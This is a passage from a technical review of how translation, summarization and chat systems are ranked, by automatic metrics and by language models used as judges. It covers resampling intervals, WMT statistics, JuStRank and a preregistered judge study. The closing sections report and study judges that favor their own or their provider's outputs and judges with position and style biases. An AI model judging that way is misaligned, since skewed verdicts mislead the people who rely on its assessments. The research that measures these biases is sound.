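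Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so these tests cannot show directly that SPA ranks them more accurately. A statistic can be stable and still be wrong. But SPA and pairwise accuracy gave the metrics similar scores, which suggests that SPA mostly measures the same thing with less noise. Lavie and colleagues found the same in WMT's 2025 data. Switching between the two statistics changed no metric's result by more than 0.033, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 significance groups and pairwise accuracy into only 10. (The sorting method can put two metrics in different groups even if the difference between them is not significant, so the groups are only a rough guide.)

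### Resampling inputs, systems or both

A confidence interval for a system-level correlation depends on whether the systems, the inputs or both are treated as random samples. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, by Deutsch, Dror and Roth, compares three versions of the bootstrap, which all use a table of scores with one row per system and one column per input. One version resamples the rows, another the columns and the third both, drawing at random with replacement until the new table is the size of the original. Each version then recalculates the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

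Resampling only the inputs gives an interval for how the metric would rank the same systems on new inputs. Resampling only the systems gives an interval for new systems on the same inputs. Resampling both gives an interval for new systems on new inputs, which is how people normally use a metric after a validation study. These intervals apply only if the new systems or inputs resemble the old ones.

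Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested the intervals on three summarization datasets. They repeatedly split the systems and inputs into random halves, calculated an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other half. The metric was QAEval, which uses questions and answers to compare a summary with a reference. The table shows how often the interval for the system-level Pearson correlation contained the other half's value.

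| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

They treat 95% coverage as the ideal and recommend resampling both systems and inputs. That target is demanding because the correlation in the second half has its own sampling error. If the two halves have independent, equally large and normally distributed errors, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second half's value only about 83% of the time. By that standard, Fisher's formula does well on SummEval and REALSumm, and resampling both gives wider intervals than necessary. Resampling only the inputs gives intervals that are too narrow by either standard. It also does worse than resampling only the systems,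 which indicates that the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty.

The resulting intervals can be very wide. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the interval for Kendall's $\tau$ was −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly. On TAC 2008, a dataset of multi-document summaries, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74, or 13% to 26% of pairs. TAC 2008 had only 48 inputs, compared with 100 for SummEval, but more than three times as many systems. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of systems may not explain the whole difference.

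Two metrics can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, because they score the same outputs and share some of their errors. Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend comparing them with a permutation test, which puts both metrics on the same scale, randomly swaps their scores for individual summaries, and counts how often the swapped scores produce a difference in correlation at least as large as the observed one. They tried it on ROUGE-1 and a deliberately weakened version that used only some of the words in each summary. The permutation test detected the difference more often than a bootstrap test, while Williams' test, for years the standard at WMT, almost never detected it.

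Williams' test has more statistical power when correlations are high. In WMT's 2019 German–English data, where the average correlation was 0.9, it found significant differences in 81 of 231 comparisons between metrics. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, it found three. A finding of no significant difference between two summarization metrics may therefore result from the test's low power.

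Thompson and colleagues found the 31% increase using a test that treats the systems as fixed, so the increase applies only to the systems in their data. Lavie and colleagues used the version that allows for new systems as well as new inputs, so their 20 groups are stronger evidence for SPA.

### Spending a rating budget

A team can spend its rating budget on more systems, on more outputs per system or on repeated ratings of the same outputs. Repeated ratings, like repeated judge runs, don't average out the real differences between outputs, so rating new outputs makes a system's average more accurate than rating the same ones again.

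For a fixed number of ratings, a system's average score is less noisy when people rate more translations once each than when they rate fewer translations several times. Based on Wei and Jia's noise estimates for 2019 translation ratings, the standard error of an average over 1,500 ratings is 0.74 points if people rate 1,500 translations once each and 1.02 points if they rate 500 translations three times each. The second design would need about 2,850 ratings to match the first.

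Repeated ratings of the same output are more useful for turn-level tests, where rater noise in each score directly lowers the correlation. They also show how well two people agree, which is a useful baseline for how well a metric agrees with people. For testing a metric only at the system level, one rating per output is better unless new outputs are expensive.

The number of systems involves a harder trade-off. Suppose a team can collect 2,000 ratings, one per output, to divide among the systems. As in the running example, quality has a variance of 0.1 across systems and single ratings have a noise variance of 0.9. The metric can score as many outputs as necessary, so its averages have almost no noise, but its biases limit its correlation with true quality to 0.9. The table shows the correlation the team should expect, with a 95% interval from Fisher's formula. The last column corrects for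 noise in the ratings by dividing both ends of the interval by the square root of the reliability of the human averages.

| Design | Expected correlation | 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 systems, 400 outputs each | 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.99 | 0.04 to 1.00 |
| 10 systems, 200 outputs each | 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| 20 systems, 100 outputs each | 0.86 | 0.68 to 0.94 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
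| 40 systems, 50 outputs each | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| 100 systems, 20 outputs each | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.99 |

With five systems, the human averages are very accurate, but the study provides almost no evidence about how the metric would do on other systems. Using 20 or 40 systems helps a great deal. Going from 40 to 100 helps little, and without the correction for unreliable ratings it makes the metric look worse than it is, because the interval no longer includes the true correlation of 0.9. The correction assumes the team knows how reliable the ratings are, but in practice the team must estimate this from the same data.

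A few dozen systems with 50 to 100 rated outputs each would be a good compromise. Systems closer in quality would each need more outputs.

Researchers can now run thousands of systems, but having people rate them is not feasible. In *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) trained 1,750 dialogue systems and tested them on 3,200 prompts. Their dataset, MMSMR, has eight human-written reference replies per prompt and includes the systems' outputs, their training settings and many metric scores. It has no human ratings, and collecting 20 per system would require 35,000 ratings.

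MMSMR can show which metrics agree with each other over about 1.5 million pairs of systems, but without human ratings it cannot show whether a metric agrees with people. Agreement between metrics could still help a team with a small rating budget choose which systems to have people rate. If two metrics rank nearly all the systems alike, human ratings of those systems will hardly show which metric is better. Ratings of systems that the metrics rank very differently would be more informative, but a sample chosen this way would not give a fair estimate of either metric's overall correlation with human ratings.

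Recent WMT evaluations have differed in how many translations they rate more than once. In 2025, people rated each translation twice in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The 2026 evaluation covered 48 systems and had 102,060 annotation items, according to *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on automatically built reference translations. Only 19.2% of its translations had more than one rating, which leaves more of the budget for new outputs or systems.

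### Ties and current practice at WMT

Turn-level statistics need a rule for which outputs to compare. Lavie and colleagues included a control metric, SENTINEL-SRC, that predicts a translation's score from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it cannot choose between them. It could still correlate fairly well with human ratings when translations of different texts are pooled, because it can predict which texts are hard to translate. Comparing only translations of the same text removes this advantage, and under that rule SENTINEL-SRC ranked in the 37th of 38 groups.

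A second problem is that people often give two translations the same score, especially when neither contains an error. Metrics that produce long decimals almost never do. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a tie as a third possible answer. With $T_{hm}$ as the number of pairs tied in both the human and the metric scores, and the other symbols as in the formula for $\tau_b$, their version of pairwise accuracy is

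$$\frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

Suppose people score four of ten pairs as ties, and a metric orders the other six correctly but never produces a tie. Its accuracy is 60%. Tie calibration addresses this by treating small differences in the metric's scores as ties, with a separate threshold for each metric. If the threshold produces ties on three of the four pairs that people tied, but also on one of the six that the metric had ordered correctly, the accuracy rises to 80%.

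The calibration picks the threshold that maximizes the metric's accuracy, so the result shows how accurate the metric can be with a well-chosen threshold. High accuracy can also hide a weakness if most pairs are ties, or if hardly any are. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting separately how often a metric's ties are correct, how many of the human ties it finds, and how well it orders the remaining pairs.

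WMT's 2025 task used this calibrated accuracy within each input at the segment level and SPA at the system level. *Hy-MT3* reports that in 2026 WMT kept SPA for systems but switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson for segments. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) introduced this statistic. For pairs of translations of the same text, it takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then computes Pearson's correlation between these differences, pooled across all texts.

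The difficulty of a text cancels out in each difference, so the result would be 1 in the first example with systems A, B and C. The statistic needs no threshold for ties, and getting the sign of a tiny difference wrong lowers a metric's score only slightly. As with any Pearson correlation, a few very large differences can strongly influence the result.

IWSLT also uses SPA to compare systems in its 2026 speech translation task.

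The 2026 WMT evaluation also changed the rating procedure, showing raters three systems' translations of a text together on the screen (WMT, 2026). *Hy-MT3* describes the segment-level measure as "screen-based", which suggests that it compares only translations that a rater saw together. If so, differences in strictness between raters would largely cancel out.

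## How well do language models used as judges rank systems?

The best language-model judges put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order as human voters do. Others do little better than chance, and a judge that agrees with a second judge may still be one of these. Judges often compare two outputs instead of scoring each one, so turning their verdicts into a ranking takes an extra step.

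### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest method is to average each system's scores. An alternative is the win rate, which ignores the size of the scores and counts only which output scored higher on the same input:

$$W_i=\frac{1}{M(N-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k\neq i}\mathbf{1}(m_{ij}>m_{kj})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so $W_i$ is the share of comparisons that system $i$ wins. The two methods can rank systems differently. If a judge gives system A's outputs 9, 6 and 6 and system B's outputs 3, 7 and 7, A has the higher mean (7.0 against 5.7), but B wins two of the three comparisons.

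Win rates are misleading when systems face different opponents. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with a weak system. B wins only 50 of 100, but against a strong system that beats the weak one 90 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry model, described earlier, corrects for this by estimating every system's strength $\theta_i$ from all the results together. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most probable. They satisfy

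$$w_i=\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{n_{ik}}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_k)}}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that system $i$ won and $n_{ik}$ is the number between $i$ and $k$. In other words, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In the example, A is $\ln(75/25) = 1.10$ above the weak system, and B is level with the strong one, which is $\ln(90/10) = 2.20$ above the weak one. The model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B would win 75% of comparisons between them.

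If every pair of systems is compared equally often and there are no ties, Bradley–Terry strengths and win rates give the same ranking. Chatbot Arena needs the Bradley–Terry model because its users' votes are spread unevenly over pairs of systems. None of these methods removes a judge's bias toward a system, since they count biased verdicts the same as unbiased ones.

### JuStRank

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) tested 48 judges on 63 systems, each of which answered the same 500 difficult prompts from the Arena Hard benchmark. Eight of the judges were reward models, which are trained to give a response a single quality score. The other 40 were ten language models, each used in four ways: giving a score from 0 to 100, choosing one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", answering yes or no when asked if the response is good (the score is the probability of "yes"), and comparing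 the response with one from an older GPT-4 model.

The human ranking came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes and included 59 of the 63 systems. The table shows five of the ten best judge models.

| Judge | Type of verdict | Aggregation | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Five labels | Win rate | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1 8B | Reward model | Mean | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison with GPT-4 | Mean | 0.82 |
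| Llama 3.1 405B | Score from 0 to 100 | Mean | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of "yes" | Mean | 0.78 |

Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.83 means the judge ordered about 92% of the pairs of systems as the voters did. With 59 systems, an approximate 95% interval is 0.77 to 0.88, so the order of the judges in the table is uncertain. Small reward models did about as well as language models many times their size.

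These are also best-case figures, because the table shows each model with its best verdict type and aggregation method. Averaged over all ten language models, $\tau$ was 0.75 for numerical scores, 0.74 for the five labels, 0.71 for comparisons with GPT-4 and 0.68 for the probability of "yes". The model and the verdict type both had large effects, while the aggregation method had no significant effect.

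The voters and the judges saw different outputs. The Chatbot Arena data did not include the prompts or responses, so Gera and colleagues compared judges' scores on Arena Hard with people's votes on other prompts. Arena Hard was designed to resemble the prompts behind those votes, but the match can't be perfect. If a system is better at Arena Hard prompts than at the voters' own, an accurate judge will seem to overrate it, so even a flawless judge might not reach a $\tau$ of 1.

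Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses. Judges that did better on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. One reason is that RewardBench measures how many errors a judge makes, but not how they are distributed across systems. Errors concentrated on one system can move it several places in the ranking, while the same number spread evenly may not change the ranking at all. Other possible reasons are that the judges' prompts differed slightly between the two tests and that some developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench.

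### Decisiveness and bias

For 968 pairs of systems, Gera and colleagues could compare the judges' win rates with the voters'. Some judges gave much more lopsided results. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve,

$$\text{judge win rate} = F(\text{human win rate};\ \alpha,\alpha)$$

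where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, the judge's win rates equal the human ones. With $\alpha = 2$, a human win rate of 0.80 becomes 0.90, and one of 0.60 becomes 0.65.

Decisiveness reduces the amount of data needed. If people prefer a system 60% of the time, about 65 independent votes give a 95% chance that the majority favors it. At 65%, about 28 are enough. Across the judges, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.55 with $\tau$. Gera and colleagues suggest that judges are more decisive than people because different voters want different things, which pulls the human win rates toward 50%, and because judges may rely on stylistic cues that identify strong systems. Their data can't show how much each contributes.

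A judge's bias toward a system is the win rate the judge gives that system minus the human win rate, averaged over the system's opponents, after correcting for decisiveness. Most judges strongly overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. The standard deviation of a judge's biases across systems had a correlation of −0.56 with $\tau$. Some negative correlation is unavoidable, because both figures measure how far the judge departs from the same votes. Biases that most judges share may come partly from the difference in prompts.

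A judge can rank systems well even if its win rates are far from the human ones. The average squared difference between the judge's and the voters' win rates was almost unrelated to $\tau$ (correlation −0.19 under Bradley–Terry aggregation). Decisive judges' win rates differ greatly from the human ones, but mostly in favor of the system that people also prefer.

### Which parts of the pipeline matter?

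In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts, the judge, the type of verdict and the aggregation method separately. They ranked 18 systems with 12 language models as judges and, like Gera and colleagues, compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The table shows Spearman correlations on the Arena Hard prompts for four of the judges.

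| Verdict and aggregation | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each output, mean | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Score for each output, Bradley–Terry | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Better of two outputs, Bradley–Terry | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Five-level comparison, Bradley–Terry | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

For the two strong judges, the method hardly mattered. With 18 systems, a correlation of 0.94 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.98, which covers every value in their columns. Llama, however, matched the human ranking much better when it chose between two outputs than when it scored them one at a time. In JuStRank, direct scores worked better than comparisons for most models. But JuStRank's comparisons were all with the same GPT-4 responses and allowed five answers. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the five-answer format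 usually did worse than a simple choice.

Averaging can fail when a weak judge gives nearly every output the same score. On prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Llama's averaged scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ranking. Converting the scores to wins and losses on each prompt raised the correlation to 0.88, because the conversion keeps small differences between responses to the same prompt. The conversion does not always help. On Arena Hard, it lowered Mixtral's correlation from 0.67 to 0.27.

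In Gao and colleagues' main results, the Arena Hard prompts gave higher correlations than AlpacaEval's for 43 of 48 combinations of judge, verdict and aggregation, though the researchers conclude that they always did. The five exceptions all involve weaker judges that scored outputs one at a time.

Comparing all 18 systems with each other in both orders takes 306 judge calls per prompt, while scoring each output takes 18. Comparing every system only with a fixed reference system takes about as few calls as scoring and worked nearly as well for most strong judges. For a fixed number of calls, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons per prompt.

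As with older metrics, systems of similar quality were harder to rank. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's $\tau$ fell by about 0.25 when the test included only systems within about 40 Arena points of each other. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes. Gao and colleagues excluded pairs with overlapping confidence intervals in the human ranking, so noise in the votes is unlikely to explain the drop.

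They also compared the two levels more cleanly than the RewardBench comparison does. Using the same prompts, outputs and human judgments from the AlpacaFarm dataset, they ranked the judges once by accuracy on single pairs of outputs and once by how well their aggregated verdicts ranked the systems. The two rankings of judges differed substantially. The system-level ranking from AlpacaFarm was much closer to the one based on Chatbot Arena, even though the systems and prompts were different. This is good evidence that a judge meant for ranking systems needs a system-level test, though it comes from only 12 judges.

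### A preregistered test

Studies like these encouraged the belief that judges that disagree with people on single outputs still rank systems reliably. Han and Kim tested this belief on the 4,000 pairs of answers described earlier. Unlike JuStRank, their study compared the judges' verdicts with human votes on the same answers. They fixed the hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main data. They would count the belief as confirmed if the judges' median agreement with single votes was below 0.6 and their median $\tau$ with the human ranking was above 0.8.

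They measured agreement with single votes by Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if it picked different answers in the two orders.

| Judge | $\kappa$ | $\tau$ | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) | Pairs without a stable match (of 23) |
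|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 3 |

The median $\kappa$ was 0.22, low as expected, but the median $\tau$ was only 0.67, so the results did not support the hypothesis. The $\kappa$ values were low partly because Han and Kim had excluded battles (single comparisons by a user) that ended in a tie, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The judges declared ties in 12–22% of battles. When they picked a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%.

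Han and Kim's results are compatible with JuStRank's higher figures, because JuStRank covered 59 systems of very different quality, while Han and Kim used nine prominent models, all from 2025. Two of their five judges still reached 0.89.

The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs for which the voters significantly preferred one system. Samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite reliably matched the voters' preference on 22 of them. Even the largest samples tested, 100 verdicts, did not reliably match it on eight pairs for Opus and 16 for Luna. On these pairs, the judge either favored the other system or had a win rate too close to 50% to match the voters reliably.

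The $\tau$ values alone can't show whether the judges' errors were systematic. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's $\tau$ was within the range these simulated judges produced. With nine systems, a ranking that looks biased can therefore result from noise.

The larger Anthropic models agreed less with voters than the small, cheap Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which compared 21 judges on several benchmarks, makes this explanation plausible. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark objectively correct answers, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a $\kappa$ of 0.88 and Haiku 4.5 had 0.65. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the two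 were much closer, at 0.49 and 0.44.

The study's main limitation is that each battle has only one human vote, so when a judge and a voter disagree, either may hold the minority view. Assessing the judge fairly requires knowing how often a second person would have agreed with the first. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied software engineering tasks where several people had rated each item. They compared the judge's agreement with the pooled human ratings to one held-out person's agreement with the rest. On all three datasets, the best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. These results concern single outputs, so the same judges might still rank systems well.

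Han and Kim's study has other limitations. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The study tested only one prompt, written in English, although at least 37% of the battles were in other languages. Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. They say they dropped it because they would have had to open another hosting account.

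### Does a second judge help?

Users without human ratings often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with their three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, by counting how many of the judges' statistically significant preferences between systems matched the voters' preferences.

| Judges | Matches | Pairs with a conclusion (of 23) |
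|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 23 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 of 23 | 23 |
| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 23 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 8 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 8 |

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite didn't help, because both made the same single mistake. When Luna was one of the two judges, 15 of the 23 comparisons ended without a conclusion.

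A second judge can help expose an unreliable one. If two judges often disagree, at least one of them is wrong about the voters' preferences. The disagreement doesn't show which one, but a small set of human votes would.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Judges can agree because they are all accurate or because they share a bias. In the running example, quality has a variance of 0.1 across systems. Suppose all the judges share a bias that also has a variance of 0.1, and each also has its own bias with a variance of 0.01. With unlimited outputs, the correlation between any two judges' averages is 0.2/0.21, or 0.95. But each judge's correlation with true quality is only $0.1/\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.21}$, or 0.69. Averaging over infinitely many such judges would raise it only to 0.71.

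In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four model judges grade 23 language models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. The judges' rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's $W$ of 0.984 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pires and colleagues write that this validates the method, but no human graded the answers. They acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness, and that the judges may all reward long or formal answers or miss subtle legal errors.

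High agreement was also likely because the models varied so widely in quality, with average grades from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10. Any judges with some ability to detect quality would mostly agree on how to rank them.

More reassuringly, the judges in Magis-Bench graded with the official marking guides, which leave less room for subjective judgment. Pires and colleagues also had a model write answers with access to those guides, as a check, and all four judges gave these answers nearly full marks. This shows that the judges can recognize an answer that covers the required points, but not that they correctly rank ordinary answers, which cover some points and miss others.

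"Self-Preference of AI Judges" (Arena, 2026), an analysis by the company behind Chatbot Arena, compared the choices of model judges with human votes. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

That figure has two possible explanations. The twelve judges may share preferences that people don't have. Or they may have correctly identified the response that most people would prefer, in battles where on average about 61% of people would choose it and 39% would not. Distinguishing these explanations would require several votes on each battle.

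Han and Kim's data have the same problem. Their three low-cost judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each picked a winner, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. An unusual vote would make all three judges disagree with the voter at once. Averaging over votes removes much of this noise, and all three judges then reached the same wrong conclusion in only one of 23 pairs. This suggests that noisy votes explain much of the shared disagreement, at least for these systems.

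Large panels don't solve the problem if the judges' errors are correlated. According to Han and Kim, Kohli (2026) found strongly correlated errors among judges on a language inference task, where the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. The formula for effective sample size also applies to judges, so a panel of nine whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 is worth about two independent judges.

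A judge that agrees with itself can also be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet both strongly favored answers in a particular position, which Qwen picked about 69% of the time. Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, but not a bias toward a style or a system.

Statistical models can give better judges more weight without human labels, up to a point. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that judge $k$ prefers system $i$ to system $j$ with probability

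$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

where $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between systems. For two systems whose strengths differ by 1, a judge with $\gamma = 2$ picks the stronger one 88% of the time and a judge with $\gamma = 0.5$ does so 62% of the time. In simulations with unequal judges, the ordinary model's confidence intervals missed the true strengths more and more often as the data grew, while the extended model's intervals remained accurate.

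The simulated judges, however, differed only in sharpness and had no shared biases. Xu and colleagues caution that $\gamma_k$ measures how well a judge fits the model's estimated ranking, not whether the judge is correct. If most of the judges have the same bias, the model can give them high values of $\gamma_k$ and treat an unbiased judge as unreliable.

Only a comparison with human judgments can rule this out. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) has 66 language models judge each other and reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments. As in JuStRank, such a large group probably contains many pairs that are easy to rank.

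### Judges that favor their own provider

A judge that favors models from its own company has a system-specific bias. Han and Kim scored each battle as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and compared the judges' scores with the voters'. A value of +0.10 in the table means that a judge would score a contest 60–40 in favor of that provider's systems when voters split it evenly.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
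|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite judges all rated their own provider's systems higher than voters did. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

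But the table doesn't show that the judges favored these systems because of who made them. Haiku, an Anthropic model, has nearly the same row as Flash-Lite, and it also favored Google and OpenAI and marked down Anthropic. The voters ranked Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places and Anthropic systems in the bottom three. Flash-Lite and Haiku may simply exaggerate differences that people also see, which would explain why they have large provider preferences yet match the human ranking best.

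Decisiveness can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favored Anthropic's systems, which voters liked least. Self-preference could explain it, but Luna, an OpenAI model, favored Anthropic's systems even more. Perhaps these systems have qualities that some judges reward and voters don't.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs higher than others that people consider equally good. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people with some accuracy. When they fine-tuned models to change this ability, models that were better at recognizing their own texts also showed more self-preference.

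Later studies try to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that a strong model may give its own responses higher scores because they are better, so they compare the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify another confounder. A judge that answered a question wrongly may not recognize the right answer, and would then prefer a wrong one whoever wrote it. After they allowed for this, only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

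The strength of self-preference seems to depend on the task. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses of equal quality for 20 models and found that stronger models often showed more self-preference. Arena's analysis found that judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. By contrast, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no self-preference when four models revised texts to meet objectively checkable requirements. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for short stories by the judge's own model family.

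*JuStRank* found self-preference in some cases, but not consistently across different ways of using the same model. In *Magis-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro gave itself 0.62 points more than the other three judges did on average. It also gave Claude 4.5 Opus 0.68 points more than the others did, so general leniency is a better explanation than self-preference.

Keeping judges from scoring their own provider's systems prevents them from favoring those systems, but it can discard much of the data. In Han and Kim's study, it would have removed 31–63% of the battles, depending on the judge. It also would not have corrected Luna's preference for Anthropic or the low scores that all five judges gave to Mistral's and Alibaba's systems. Comparing a judge's win rates with a sample of human votes for each system can reveal bias toward the judge's own provider as well as bias for or against others.
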